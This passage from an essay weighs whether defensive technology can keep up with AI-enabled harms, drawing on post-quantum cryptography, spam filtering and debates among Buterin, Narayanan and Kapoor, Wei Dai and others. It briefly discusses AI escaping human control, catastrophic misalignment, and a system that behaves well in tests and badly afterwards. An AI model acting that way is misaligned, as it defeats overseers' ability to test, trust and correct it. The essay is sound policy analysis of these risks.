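Encryption protects payments, passwords and private messages with calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody could yet build, could reverse some of the most widely used of these calculations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. During those years researchers tried to break each other's proposals, and in 2022 two of them broke a promising candidate in about an hour on a single processor core.

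In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had called for an immediate move to those standards.

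The replacement had been available for more than two years, so the delay did not come from having to invent one. Even two of the world's most advanced technology companies had planned to wait several more years. Replacing cryptography is slow because it is built into phones, bank cards, medical devices and many other products, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

This is the most encouraging of the three security cases for technological optimists, because people built the defence before they needed it. But it was a mixed remedy, since a government agency had spent eight years organising the work. Cryptographers were also lucky that the replacement they had prepared against quantum computers also protected against AI that does mathematics.

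The two companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. That gives defenders a head start like the one in the last row of the table, but it may be short because, as the companies point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work. Even a quick switch to a stronger method cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded under a weak one, because the eavesdropper can keep them and read them later.

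### Harms that allow no second attempt

Remedies for older information technologies usually followed years of harm. Germany's rulers agreed on the rules of 1648 after thirty years of war, and Congress passed its spam law nearly ten years after the green card advertisement. Enough people survived these mistakes to learn from them and try again. An AI disaster that killed everyone, or left a small group permanently in control, would allow no second attempt. Buterin observes that the next version of a technology often fixes the last one's problems, but that would not help after such a disaster.

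*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that some damage could become permanent if it went unchecked even briefly. It adds that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood. We cannot determine from history how likely such a disaster is, because historians can study only disasters that somebody survived.

People can build defences in advance, as the cryptographers did. Bernardi and colleagues give another example, in which the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. But cryptographers knew from Shor's result exactly which calculations would fail, thirty years before NIST published the replacements. Nobody has an equally exact description of how an AI system might escape human control, so engineers cannot test a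 defence against it with the same confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection differently. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. They consider this risk speculative, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. They argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

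This argument depends on organisations being careful, and the NCSC found many that were not. A company that leaves decades-old flaws in its website may be no stricter about testing its AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a system's internal workings. People who fear an irreversible disaster doubt that developers will learn to do this well enough in time.

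### Is manipulation easier than protection?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money preceded Bitcoin, doubts that AI will help defenders more than attackers when the target is a person's mind. He argues that manipulating somebody is a straightforward optimisation problem. A program can try thousands of messages, count how many people click, pay or change their vote, and keep whatever works. Training an AI to protect people is harder because its makers have no comparable measure of success. Someone who changes her mind after a conversation may have learned something or been tricked, and an observer may be unable to tell which.

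The experiments on political persuasion partly support him, but chatbots also talked people out of conspiracy theories, so defenders can use the same skill.

The asymmetry disappears when defenders can measure their success as clearly as attackers can. With email, spammers could count their sales, but the people who built filters had an equally clear measure in users' spam reports. Wei Dai's objection is therefore strong for info defence and weak for most cyber defence.

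He also worries that AI could undermine decentralisation. Copies of a single AI system might coordinate far more easily than human employees do, which could help very large organisations outcompete small ones. Email became concentrated among a few providers even without that advantage. He is also concerned that AI may advance science and technology faster than ethics. Researchers can check a proof or an experiment and use the result in training, but they have no agreed way to check an answer about what people ought to value.

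### Does AI belong with the printing press?

All of these lessons depend on AI resembling earlier technologies, and Buterin doubts that it does. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes his description of AI as "a new type of mind". In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin described two groups to which AI might belong. One is a 500-year series of inventions, such as the printing press, that angered many people but turned out well. The other is a much rarer series of events in which a new species replaced a less intelligent or less powerful one, often cruelly. He put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 8 or 9 per cent.

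Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are no more intelligent agents than a library's card catalogue is. In their view, the models summarise and reorganise what people have written, much as market prices summarise what people want and can supply. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long spoken of markets and bureaucracies as if they had intentions, and that much talk about AI draws on those older debates.

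In an article published in March 2025, Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems might be different. The agent that broke into the Argentine organisation is already hard to compare with a card catalogue, because it worked out its own steps towards a goal over 90 minutes. But a person had chosen the target and wanted the result, so the agent was not acting like a new species either.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It still allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, and insists that nobody should slow down defence while adversaries speed up attack.

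History gives the strong technological claim little support, whether or not AI resembles print and radio. If it does, the earlier cases apply, but institutions did much to reduce the harms in those cases. If AI is something new, the earlier cases are a weak guide, and an optimist cannot use them as evidence that better technology will cure its harms.

### What each view would pay for

A government that believed the strong claim would pay for better flaw-finders, filters and encryption, and leave customers to adopt them. In the three security cases, most of that money would have gone to the tools, which were already ahead of their adoption. Buterin would subsidise open-source defensive tools that are hard to sell at a profit, and use liability to push people to adopt them. Nielsen's point that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply, supports the case for subsidy.

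Bernardi and colleagues expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build such systems, supervising them all becomes impractical. Bernardi and colleagues would therefore spend more on adaptation, which means reducing the harm that an AI capability does once people have it.

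"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. For a cyberattack on a hospital, avoidance might be an agreement between countries to prosecute the attackers, defence might be AI that finds and patches software flaws, and remedy might be backup power and a rehearsed plan for restoring the computers. Backup power would also help in a storm, so a hospital can justify buying it without first deciding how dangerous AI will become.

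Bernardi and colleagues also want governments to require reports of AI incidents, and companies to use staged release, in which a new model reaches a limited group before everyone else. In the patching example, staged release could provide the 26-day head start, as long as the early users included the people who had to write the patches.

Narayanan and Kapoor aim for resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They propose incident reports, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. They would also strengthen institutions that have little to do with computers, such as the free press. But they reject nonproliferation, policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on the same few systems. A flaw in one widely used model could then expose every product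 built on it. They cautiously favour releasing models openly, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Both sides can cite the attacks of autumn 2026. Some attackers used older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome, and this risk is the usual argument against releasing such models. But nobody can recall those models now, so defenders need good tools of their own. The cryptographic weaknesses are a harder case for advocates of openness. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods immediately, attackers could have begun work while most of the internet still used the old encryption. But withholding details for some months is much less restrictive than permanently controlling who may build AI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against.

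Optimists can fairly object that institutions are often slow and that the wrong people sometimes take control of them. NIST took eight years to produce its standards, and the Nazis took over German radio. Buterin adds that safety rules usually exempt a government's own military, which he thinks is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. These are strong reasons to be wary of any body that decides what people may say or build, but weaker reasons to oppose one that sets a deadline for installing patches, because a future government could do little harm with that power.

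Companies can also apply such pressure. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method that websites used to help prove their identity, was weaker than its designers had intended. Many sites kept using it until browser makers announced that they would reject it. They began rejecting it in 2017. Browser makers could eventually reject sites without post-quantum encryption too. That would probably be faster than passing a law in every country, but it would give a few companies the kind of power over websites that Google and Yahoo already have over email.
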